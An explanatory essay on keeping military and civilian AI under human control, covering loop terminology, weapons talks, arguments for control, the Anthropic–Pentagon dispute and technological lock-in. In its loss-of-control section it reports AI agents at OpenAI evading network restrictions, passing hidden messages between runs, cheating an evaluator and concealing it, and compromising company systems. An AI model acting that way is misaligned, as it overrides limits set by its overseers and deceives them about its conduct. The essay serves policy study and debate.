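# Keeping military and civilian AI under human control, and the case for acting before it spreads too widely

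## What is human control of AI, and who wants it secured now?

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to direct what an AI system does, notice when it goes wrong, and stop or change it in time. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed how much control a soldier must keep over a weapon that picks its own targets. Lawmakers have asked a similar question about software that sorts job applicants or helps diagnose patients. In 2026, the UN Secretary-General and Pope Leo XIV each addressed weapons and civilian AI together, and both urged quick action, arguing that control will be harder to secure later.

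*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines human control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and interrupt the action while that still changes the outcome. Those people are accountable if they fail to do so. The paper distinguishes technical control, which means someone is able to stop the system, from institutional control, which means someone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. An off switch that no employee has permission to use provides only technical control.

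### The terms

Most discussions start from where a person stands relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the Pentagon's definitions. With a human *in the loop*, a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A fire-and-forget missile is an example because a person picks the target before the missile steers itself to it. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon can choose and engage targets by itself, but an operator watches and can halt it, as when a sailor stands by to stop a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody takes part after activation. An example would be a drone that hunts for vehicles where jamming has cut its radio link.

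A human who chose a missile's target counts as "in the loop" even if nobody can call the missile back. Writers in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, have suggested dropping "loop" terms for autonomous weapons because they falsely imply continuous human oversight.

An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a definition, but this one is close to the Pentagon's. Such a weapon need not be new or contain any AI, as Laurent Gisel, who heads the arms unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), said at a UN press briefing in August 2026. He gave defensive weapons on ships as a long-standing example.

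A *decision-support system* may contain a lot of AI, but formally it only makes recommendations and a person decides. Software that helps clinicians detect tumours, discussed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is a civilian example. Military versions recommend targets to an officer.

*Meaningful human control*, a phrase mainly from the weapons debate, requires more than a person's presence. The person must understand the system, be able to foresee its effects, have time to decide and be able to stop it. A commander plausibly has meaningful control when sending a weapon over empty desert for twenty minutes, knowing how it tells a tank from a truck and being able to call it off. The claim is much weaker if the commander sends the same weapon over a town for a day. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies the idea to medicine: a physician who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion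 must be able to change the result, and the change must take effect. The draft text in Geneva instead uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the form and timing of control vary with the situation.

In civilian law, the term is *human oversight*. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, quoted in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A recruiter who can overrule a program's ranking of applicants has this kind of oversight. The requirement will not apply to such programs until 2 December 2027, according to the revised timetable set out by the law firm Arthur Cox.

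*Loss of control* is the hardest of these terms to define. The *International AI Safety Report* uses it only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording for planning emergency responses. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a broader definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), under which people need only lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that existing definitions varied so much that it proposed a scale running from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control.

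An incident at OpenAI shows why the choice of definition matters. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) got around network restrictions during the company's internal training and evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of evaluations restarting. The incident does not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because OpenAI was able to end it. It does seem to meet the EU's, though only temporarily,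 because for weeks OpenAI could not reliably direct its own systems and was not fully aware of this.

People can also lose control of AI by passively ceding it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include this as well as AI systems actively undermining control measures.

### Control over what?

People can control a single action, a system's design and limits, or a technology as a whole, and distinguishing the three makes it easier to see how people might cede control passively. In a hospital, a radiologist controls an action by overruling the software's reading of one scan. Managers and engineers control the system by deciding which scans the software may read and when it must refer a case to a doctor. A health ministry controls the technology if it can change how all hospitals use such software, or withdraw it.

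This division roughly follows one that the European Commission's expert group on AI drew in 2019. As quoted in *Human Agency and Oversight*, the group considered a human "in the loop" only if they can intervene in every decision cycle, which it thought was neither possible nor desirable in many cases. "On the loop" covers intervention during design as well as monitoring, so it is wider than the Pentagon's phrase. The group's third term, "in command", means being able to oversee a system's whole activity, including its social and economic effects, and to decide not to use it at all. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) follows a similar progression, from override buttons through design to regulation and audit.

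Someone can have one kind of control and lack another. The sailor does not approve each shot from the ship's gun, but the navy decides what the gun may fire at and can take it off the ship. A health service might let doctors overrule the software every time and still be unable to give it up, because too few people can still read the scans without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same problem more generally, where an organisation keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. According to the paper, control is a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines, and putting a human in the decision chain does not establish it.

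Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, go further and define control without mentioning AI, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to set and revise goals, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and parts of the system that do not work against each other. By this definition, a society could lose control of its food supply through AI disruption alone, even if no AI gained control of anything. It could also keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling every AI system. The definition covers cases the narrower ones miss, but it is less useful for arguing that action is urgent. Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for losing control in this sense has existed for a long time, so that potential alone does not show that anything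 must happen this year.

### Who is calling for control, and in what terms

The weapons appeal is older and more specific. In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, called on states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. Their appeal, the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, gave weapons controlled by machine-learning algorithms as an example. They called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that people must not cross. For all other autonomous weapons, they proposed limits on where, when and for how long a force may use them, on the types of target and on the scale of force. They also called for effective supervision and the ability to switch the weapons off in time. They wrote that it was "not too late to take action" and that states should conclude a treaty by 2026.

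Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, before states had begun to negotiate. In a text published by the ICRC, they described the world as "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". They argued for acting early, saying that future generations will ask whether leaders acted when they could still set limits, "before these weapons proliferated beyond control". Their request was more modest than in 2023, when they had asked states to finish a treaty by 2026; now they asked states to start on one. At the November conference to which they directed this request, states agreed to two more years of talks but did not commit to binding rules, AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reported.

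At the UN briefing, Gisel explained that the proposed bans cover unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people, with restrictions for the rest, so the appeal is narrower than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. He said there was no confirmed evidence that fully autonomous weapons had targeted human beings, though he saw things moving in that direction. Activists told AP in November that armed drones able to strike independently had already appeared in a few conflict zones but were not widely used. The appeal therefore mostly asks states to forbid such weapons before their use becomes normal.

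Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Geneva talks, had made the same point in March. He told Reuters that if states wait, "it almost gets to a stage where you're too late", because technology will overtake them. The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* carried the interview, along with the opposing view of Russia and the United States that existing law is enough.

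Guterres extended the case for human control to civilian AI on 6 July 2026, when he opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva at which every country had a seat. He had earlier said that the aim was to make human control "a technical reality — not a slogan", according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI*. In the July speech, which the UN press office published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he said that in high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, "machines can inform, but humans must decide". The meeting concerned civilian AI, but he also discussed weapons because the same models and chips have moved onto the battlefield. He said that some lines "cannot be uncrossed" and that there was still time to act, but not much.

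One of Guterres's reasons for acting soon was that a handful of companies and countries hold the computing power, data and talent, and he argued that this concentration will be harder to reverse the longer governments wait. This differs from the concern in the joint appeals that weapons will end up in too many hands. Both problems could make control harder, but they call for different remedies. A policy that spreads AI more widely might reduce concentration while making the spread of weapons worse.

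On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, which is one of the highest forms of teaching in the Catholic Church. He addressed it to everyone, not only the world's 1.4 billion Catholics. The Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) reports that he said at the launch that AI "needs to be disarmed". He meant not only taking it out of weapons but also freeing it from ways of thinking that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. He compared AI with nuclear energy and said that every great technical power needs moral discernment and "public control". In the encyclical, he objects to leaving decisions about AI to a small technological elite, and contrasts the Tower of Babel with the rebuilding of Jerusalem, a slower job that a whole community shared.

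Leo is therefore asking mainly for control over the technology, whereas Guterres's rule for judges and doctors concerns control over individual actions. Leo wants AI to be built patiently, but he wants rules for it fairly soon. AP lists him among those who want quick action on AI weapons before they become too common to regulate easily.

### The argument in premises

These speakers differ in emphasis, and none of them sets out the case formally. Their combined case is roughly as follows, with each step beside a question for testing it.

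1. Human control of AI is worth having. *Why keep people in control, and why of civilian AI as well as weapons?*
2. People can lose it. *How far has AI spread, and can it still be steered? Does putting a person in charge give real control?*
3. As AI systems spread, control becomes harder to secure or regain. *Why would control get harder as systems spread? What do earlier technologies show about acting early?*
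4. Workable measures exist now. *What rules could keep weapons under human control, and what rules civilian AI?*
5. Therefore governments should act now. *What is the case for waiting?*

The conclusion follows from the four premises above only if we also assume that early rules will do less damage than delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the choice between them as a dilemma, because acting on limited evidence might produce ineffective or even harmful policies, while waiting could leave society vulnerable.

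A second weak point is the word "control", which can mean control over a technology or over its single actions. Premise 3 is most plausible for control over a technology. Withdrawing a program from a thousand hospitals is harder than withdrawing it from one, but a doctor can overrule it as easily in the thousandth hospital as in the first. Many of the measures offered under premise 4 instead secure control over single actions, by requiring that a person approve them or be able to stop them. A legislature could accept every premise, require this kind of oversight for every action, and still find in ten years that nobody can withdraw the technology.

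## Why keep people in control, and why of civilian AI as well as weapons?

Advocates of human control appeal to dignity, legal accountability, the need to catch errors, protection from AI with aims of its own, and democracy. Some of these reasons require a person to approve each action, while others require only that people be able to limit or withdraw a system. Several are much stronger for weapons than for civilian software.

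### Dignity

According to the dignity argument, killing a person is too serious a decision to leave to a machine that matches sensor readings to a profile. The machine does not understand what a life is worth, and whoever wrote the profile did so without knowing who would fit it. The killing is therefore wrong even if the target is lawful.

This argument works best against weapons that select people, which the ICRC wants to ban, and does little against a gun that shoots down missiles. Read literally, it also seems to condemn artillery, since a shell can't grasp what a life is worth and a gunner firing at a grid square rarely knows who is there. But the gunner's commander chose that place at that moment and can explain why. When a weapon searches for people who fit a description, nobody has chosen the particular person or place.

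Palmer Luckey, who founded the arms company Anduril, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in 2025 that the real choice is between smart weapons and dumb ones, and that there is nothing morally superior about a land mine that cannot tell a school bus from Russian armour. He is right that a mine that can tell them apart is better. But his example concerns weapons that target vehicles, which the ICRC's proposals would restrict rather than forbid, and it does not show that machines should pick out people. Most states have also banned anti-personnel mines, through the Ottawa treaty of 1997, rather than trying to make them smarter.

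Dignity requires less human involvement in benefits decisions than in the use of weapons. Few people would feel insulted if a program approved their housing benefit in two seconds. Someone whose claim it rejects may want reasons and a hearing from a person who can change the outcome, but that hearing can come after the decision. EU data protection law takes roughly this approach. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, and where it allows them, it generally gives people a right to human intervention. Someone killed by a weapon can't appeal, so any human consideration has to come before the strike.

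### Legal judgement and accountability

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no formula for weighing the destruction of a bridge against the deaths of a family, and the bridge's military value may change within an hour as the front moves. Many lawyers conclude that a person has to make this judgement and answer for it.

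Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that machines might obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. It feels no fear or anger, and it could record what the soldiers beside it do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians or their property, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour.

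Arkin's claim depends on machines reaching that standard, and he has supported a moratorium on deploying them until they do. It is hard to know when they have. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI can fail abruptly outside the conditions of its training and testing. A targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests might misidentify them in a desert, and because such models are partly opaque, an army might not find out until it was at war. Every copy of the model would also have the same flaw, whereas different soldiers make different mistakes.

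Autonomous weapons can also make it hard to hold anyone accountable. If one wrongly kills a family, the commander may not have foreseen it, the programmer may have finished work years earlier, and nobody can punish the machine. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who created the chatbot ELIZA in 1966, feared that systems built for efficiency would dilute responsibility in this way (Kritski and Almeida, 2026, *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*).

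Lawmakers can partly fix this by making someone liable regardless of fault. A carmaker or a hospital then has to pay for harm that no employee intended, and its insurer has a reason to press for caution. This works less well in war, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and the main US law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims arising from combat in wartime. Accountability is therefore a good reason to require a commander who understands the weapon and decides to use it. It is a weaker reason to require human approval of every shot, and a still weaker reason to require human control of civilian AI, where liability can provide some of the accountability.

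### Errors and escalation

People can catch mistakes that a machine has no way of recognising, but they also make mistakes that a machine does not. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after reporting that it was descending towards them. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded it climbing.

Statistical formulas often beat experts at routine prediction. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were substantially more accurate in at most 16% of the studies. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested an algorithm trained on New York City bail cases. In simulations, following its predictions could have cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing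 by up to 42% without increasing crime.

These results count against requiring a person to approve every decision, because someone who overrides a better predictor will often make things worse. But they aren't a reason to give up control over the system, since a fault in a program can affect everyone at once, while one judge's prejudice affects only the cases in one courtroom. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme replaced officials' manual checks with a simple calculation, involving no AI, that spread welfare claimants' annual income evenly over the year. It wrongly billed hundreds of thousands of people whose earnings had varied. The claimants needed someone with the authority to stop the scheme, which ran for more than three years.

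Military errors carry the further danger that an enemy may respond to them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an AI weapon on a border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. They add that uncertainty about AI weapons can drive an arms race even before anyone deploys them, since policymakers would rather overestimate the technology than under-invest in it.

Civilian systems can escalate too. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices down by several per cent in minutes, and an automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped to stop the fall. No person could have stepped in that quickly, but the exchange had set up the pause in advance. No comparable authority could impose a pause on two hostile armies. A person who can wait before firing back is an unreliable substitute, though there may be no better one. A ship's defence against incoming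 missiles is an exception, because the ship could be sunk while waiting for a person's approval. In that case, people have to keep control by setting limits on the system in advance.

### AI with aims nobody chose

An AI system might do roughly what its developers intended, but do it badly. It might also pursue goals that nobody gave it, because developers train models by rewarding behaviour and cannot fully inspect what goals the models have learned.

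In September 2026, several employees of the AI developer Anthropic warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes one who wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than humans reliably pursues the goals people intend.

This risk is not specific to military AI. The OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face did damage without a weapon. Of all the reasons for control, this one therefore extends most naturally to both civilian and military AI. But it gives little support to approving actions one at a time, because a model with hidden aims could propose a long series of sensible steps. People need to be able to restrict the system and shut it down.

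Nobody can yet verify that a model has excellent values, though one that did might do more good unrestrained. A few years of needless restraint would delay cures and economic growth, but the harm from misplaced trust might be impossible to undo. It is also unclear how well restraint would work. In TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*, Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, finds it odd that some AI leaders expect AI to find solutions nobody has thought of, but not to find ways around people's constraints.

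### Democracy, and control by a few

New York could use a bail algorithm to jail fewer people or to reduce crime, and more accurate predictions could not settle which goal to choose. That choice depends on what people value, and those who live with the result have a claim to make the decision, even if they choose badly. The same is true of deciding how much risk to civilians a country's armed forces may accept.

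Human control does not guarantee any of this. A dictator's army of obedient machines would be firmly under human control. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people refuse. Arkin wants robots that would refuse unlawful orders, but a government planning atrocities could leave that feature out.

In democracies, the worry is that a few companies and officials will decide for everyone. Goldman (2026), writing in Fortune, saw Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a sign of how concentrated this power already is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS he is deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and individuals making such decisions. When asked who had elected him and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he answered "nobody", according to tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju*. The democratic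 case is therefore for human control that courts, legislatures and voters can check.

### Should people ever hand decisions over?

In November 2026 AI executives argued publicly about whether people should deliberately give up some control. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it.

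Supporters of handing control to AI argue that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, or stop. Similarly, they say, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control would be irrational and perhaps unethical. Mills connected this view with Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

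Rivals had already begun to object, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for all future agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his post, in which he compared government by AI with autocracy. He wrote that people have defended autocracy for millennia as faster and more decisive than democracy, and that even if they were right, this would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes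 a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's stated position on government is close to that of his rivals. He accused some of them of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they talk about human agency while selling the same kind of automation. The unresolved problem is where tasks end and government begins. Ranking defendants for bail and ranking patients for a kidney are both tasks, and a society that automated enough of these would hand over much of its government without ever voting to do so. Castro quotes a similar fear from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

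The comparison with driving supports handing a decision to AI only where the decision resembles driving. Almost everyone agrees that cars should not hit people, crashes are easy to count, and a regulator can take a dangerous model off the road. We have no comparable way to measure good government, and a superintelligence that ran a country might be very hard to remove.

Amodei did name one kind of task he may want to limit. Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude, its AI model, to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. But Amodei did not say where the line should be, and Anthropic reported in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September.

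### The same AI in both domains

The practical reason to cover weapons and civilian AI together is that they are often the same AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say the gap between civilian and military applications is unusually small. The military systems they list include Defense Llama, from the American company Scale AI, and ChatBIT, from China's army. Both are built on Llama models, which Meta had released for anyone to download. Military programmes also recruit civilian researchers, and other researchers may not realise their work has ended up in a weapon. Governments restrict exports of AI chips partly because the same chips can be used in a hospital or a weapons laboratory.

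Civilian AI law leaves out most military uses. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security.

The AI Act's preamble justifies exempting military AI on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for lethal force. The exemption is limited, so a military system would come under the Act if a police force borrowed it. But international law also leaves a gap. Many states have a treaty duty to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but international humanitarian law does not require a company to test a general-purpose model before selling it or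 to protect it from theft.

Shared technology does not by itself justify shared rules. Tanks and trams are both made with steel, for example, but nobody proposes covering them with one treaty. The case for shared rules is strongest while a developer is training, testing and securing a model that could still have either military or civilian uses. Once a customer has turned the model into a targeting aid or a benefits checker, the risks are different, and the rules might need to be different too.

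### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows how hard it can be to settle who controls a shared model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than those for the public, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

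Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, the company might never have found out.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that the legislators who wrote existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He did not object to autonomous weapons on principle. Mills reports that Amodei told CBS in February that democracies might eventually need them if adversaries deployed them first.

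Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk" and barring military contractors from doing any business with it.

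The two sides said they agreed about the uses. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had said that the Pentagon did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. They disagreed about who should be able to forbid them. Hegseth wanted the president and the military to have that power. Anthropic wanted the limits in its contract so that they would remain even if the Pentagon changed its mind.

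Anthropic sued in two courts under two laws and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely in its favour on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, and that Hegseth had misused a law about sabotage by adversaries. The Pentagon could not impose these penalties on Anthropic, though it could choose another supplier.

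The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, under a 2018 law with broader wording. The law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*), and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

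The September appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not ban Claude across the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the full court acts.

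Anthropic cited AI's unpredictability as a reason not to trust Claude with killing, and the Pentagon cited it as a reason not to trust Anthropic. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas in the majority, called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of this kind. If so, replacing Anthropic with another supplier doesn't reduce the risk.

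In this dispute, the democratic reason for control also conflicts with the other reasons. Unlike Anthropic, the Pentagon answers to an elected president, and Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department, not to private companies. But if officials can blacklist a company over its safeguards, other companies may offer fewer of them. Seventeen former national security officials made this argument to the D.C. Circuit, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that Catholic theologians also backed the company, arguing that its position fits Church teaching.

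Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance. Congress could decide this by statute, which would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used. A contract gives much weaker protection, because the Pentagon can switch suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

### The case for separate treatment

There are still good reasons to write separate rules for military and civilian AI. In war, soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, within the limits of international humanitarian law. In peacetime, police may kill only as a last resort, and a benefits office has to follow administrative and data protection law. Guterres proposed a rule that humans must decide in fields such as justice and healthcare. Applied to weapons, that rule would stop a ship's gun from firing at a missile on its own, while a rule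 that let the gun fire would be far too loose for a criminal court.

Weapons and civilian AI also differ in which kinds of control are useful. A commander can limit a weapon's area, duration and targets before launch, but may have no chance to correct anything afterwards. A benefits agency can offer appeals, audits and refunds. Civilian regulators can also demand to see how a system works, whereas armies keep their systems secret from the states that would want to check them.

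Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry about civilian AI being used in weapons, but they want separate rules for AI weapons, partly to protect civilian research. If governments cannot tell which AI matters militarily, they may restrict all of it, for example by blocking publications or limiting researchers' travel. The proposed rules would cover any system that depends on machine learning and helps decide on the use of lethal force, with or without human oversight, if it poses risks specific to AI. They would cover targeting software that only makes recommendations, which the usual definition of an autonomous weapon excludes, but not a radiology program.

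A joint deal might also fail altogether. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have still not produced binding rules, and because they run by consensus, a single state can block a text. The AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both leave out defence, and governments might not have agreed to either if it had been included. Tying civilian rules to weapons rules would let the states least willing to limit their weapons hold up protections for patients and benefit claimants. Separate rules risk leaving models with both military and civilian uses covered by neither. Lawmakers could close much of that gap through civilian law alone, by giving developers duties that apply before any customer, military or civilian, receives the model.

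## Why would control get harder as systems spread?

It helps to impose duties on developers before they sell a model, while it is still easy to change. The worry that technologies become harder to change as they spread predates modern AI. Its best-known version is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy.

### The Collingridge dilemma

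Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Collingridge's example was the car, according to Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Once those effects were obvious, changing the car meant changing many other things that had come to depend on it.

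Better research only partly solves this, because some effects don't exist until many people use a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes this point about new technologies in general. Laboratory tests can measure how accurately a program ranks job applicants, but they can't easily measure what happens when every employer in a city uses it and they all reject the same people.

Collingridge thought trying to forecast better was hopeless. He advised people to make decisions they can easily correct, where mistakes are discovered quickly and cheaply, do little damage in the meantime, and cost little to fix. Following this advice means keeping alternatives available, preferring many small installations to a few huge ones, avoiding large fixed costs, and continuing to monitor a technology after adopting it. Nuclear power did badly by these standards because plants are large and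 expensive and take years to build.

AI does well on some of these standards and badly on others. When a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can change it overnight. But only a few companies can train the most capable models, so a customer who wants a real alternative may not find one.

Croy objects that nobody can say early on how much correctability is worth paying for. In 1908 people could not have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because they did not know they would need to monitor it. And if we know nothing about a technology's future, we have no reason to prefer the correctable version to any other. But Croy thinks knowledge comes in degrees. The effects of electric cars were far easier to predict in 1990 than those of petrol cars in 1908. He wants developers to pursue some correctable designs, but does not insist that every design be correctable.

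This seems right for AI, because we understand some uses of it much better than others. After Robodebt, governments have a good idea of how automated benefits decisions go wrong, but they know much less about AI that helps design its successors.

### How systems become hard to withdraw

Collingridge called the late stage "entrenchment". Economists use the term *lock-in* when leaving a technology would be so expensive or disruptive that people keep it even when a better option exists. At least six mechanisms can make AI harder to control as it spreads.

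#### Increasing returns and switching costs

Suppose an army links its drones, artillery and headquarters through one targeting program. Each unit that joins makes the program more useful to the others, because the shared map covers more of the battlefield. After five years, the army has trained its officers and bought its radios to fit the program. It would have to retrain those officers and replace those radios if it withdrew the program, perhaps during a war.

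Switching can be similarly expensive for companies. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) warns that firms which write software with AI may come to depend on one model to produce all their other systems. Switching suppliers can mean retraining and retesting models, rebuilding engineers' workflows and retraining staff, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025).

*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), however, concludes that customers are generally less tied to an AI supplier than to an ordinary software vendor, because several suppliers offer comparable models and a firm that builds its own software keeps the code. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is consistent with this, since OpenAI announced a replacement deal within hours, but the Pentagon was only changing suppliers. Competition that makes such changes easier may also make it harder to give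 up AI altogether, because organisations come to assume that some model will always be available.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts a formula for lock-in from the economist Brian Arthur. The benefit to each user is P/C + rn, where P is how often the AI succeeds, C is the effort of using it, n is the number of users, and r is what each user gains when another one joins. Beyond some level of use, P starts to fall because errors spread unnoticed and people lose the ability to spot them, but rn keeps rising. For example, if each new group of users lowers the value of everyone's results by 2 units and adds 3 units of convenience, people will keep joining while the work gets worse.

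#### Loss of skills and staff

A benefits office that lets a program decide claims will probably stop hiring caseworkers. Ten years later its managers can still switch the program off, but perhaps nobody there knows how to assess a disability claim.

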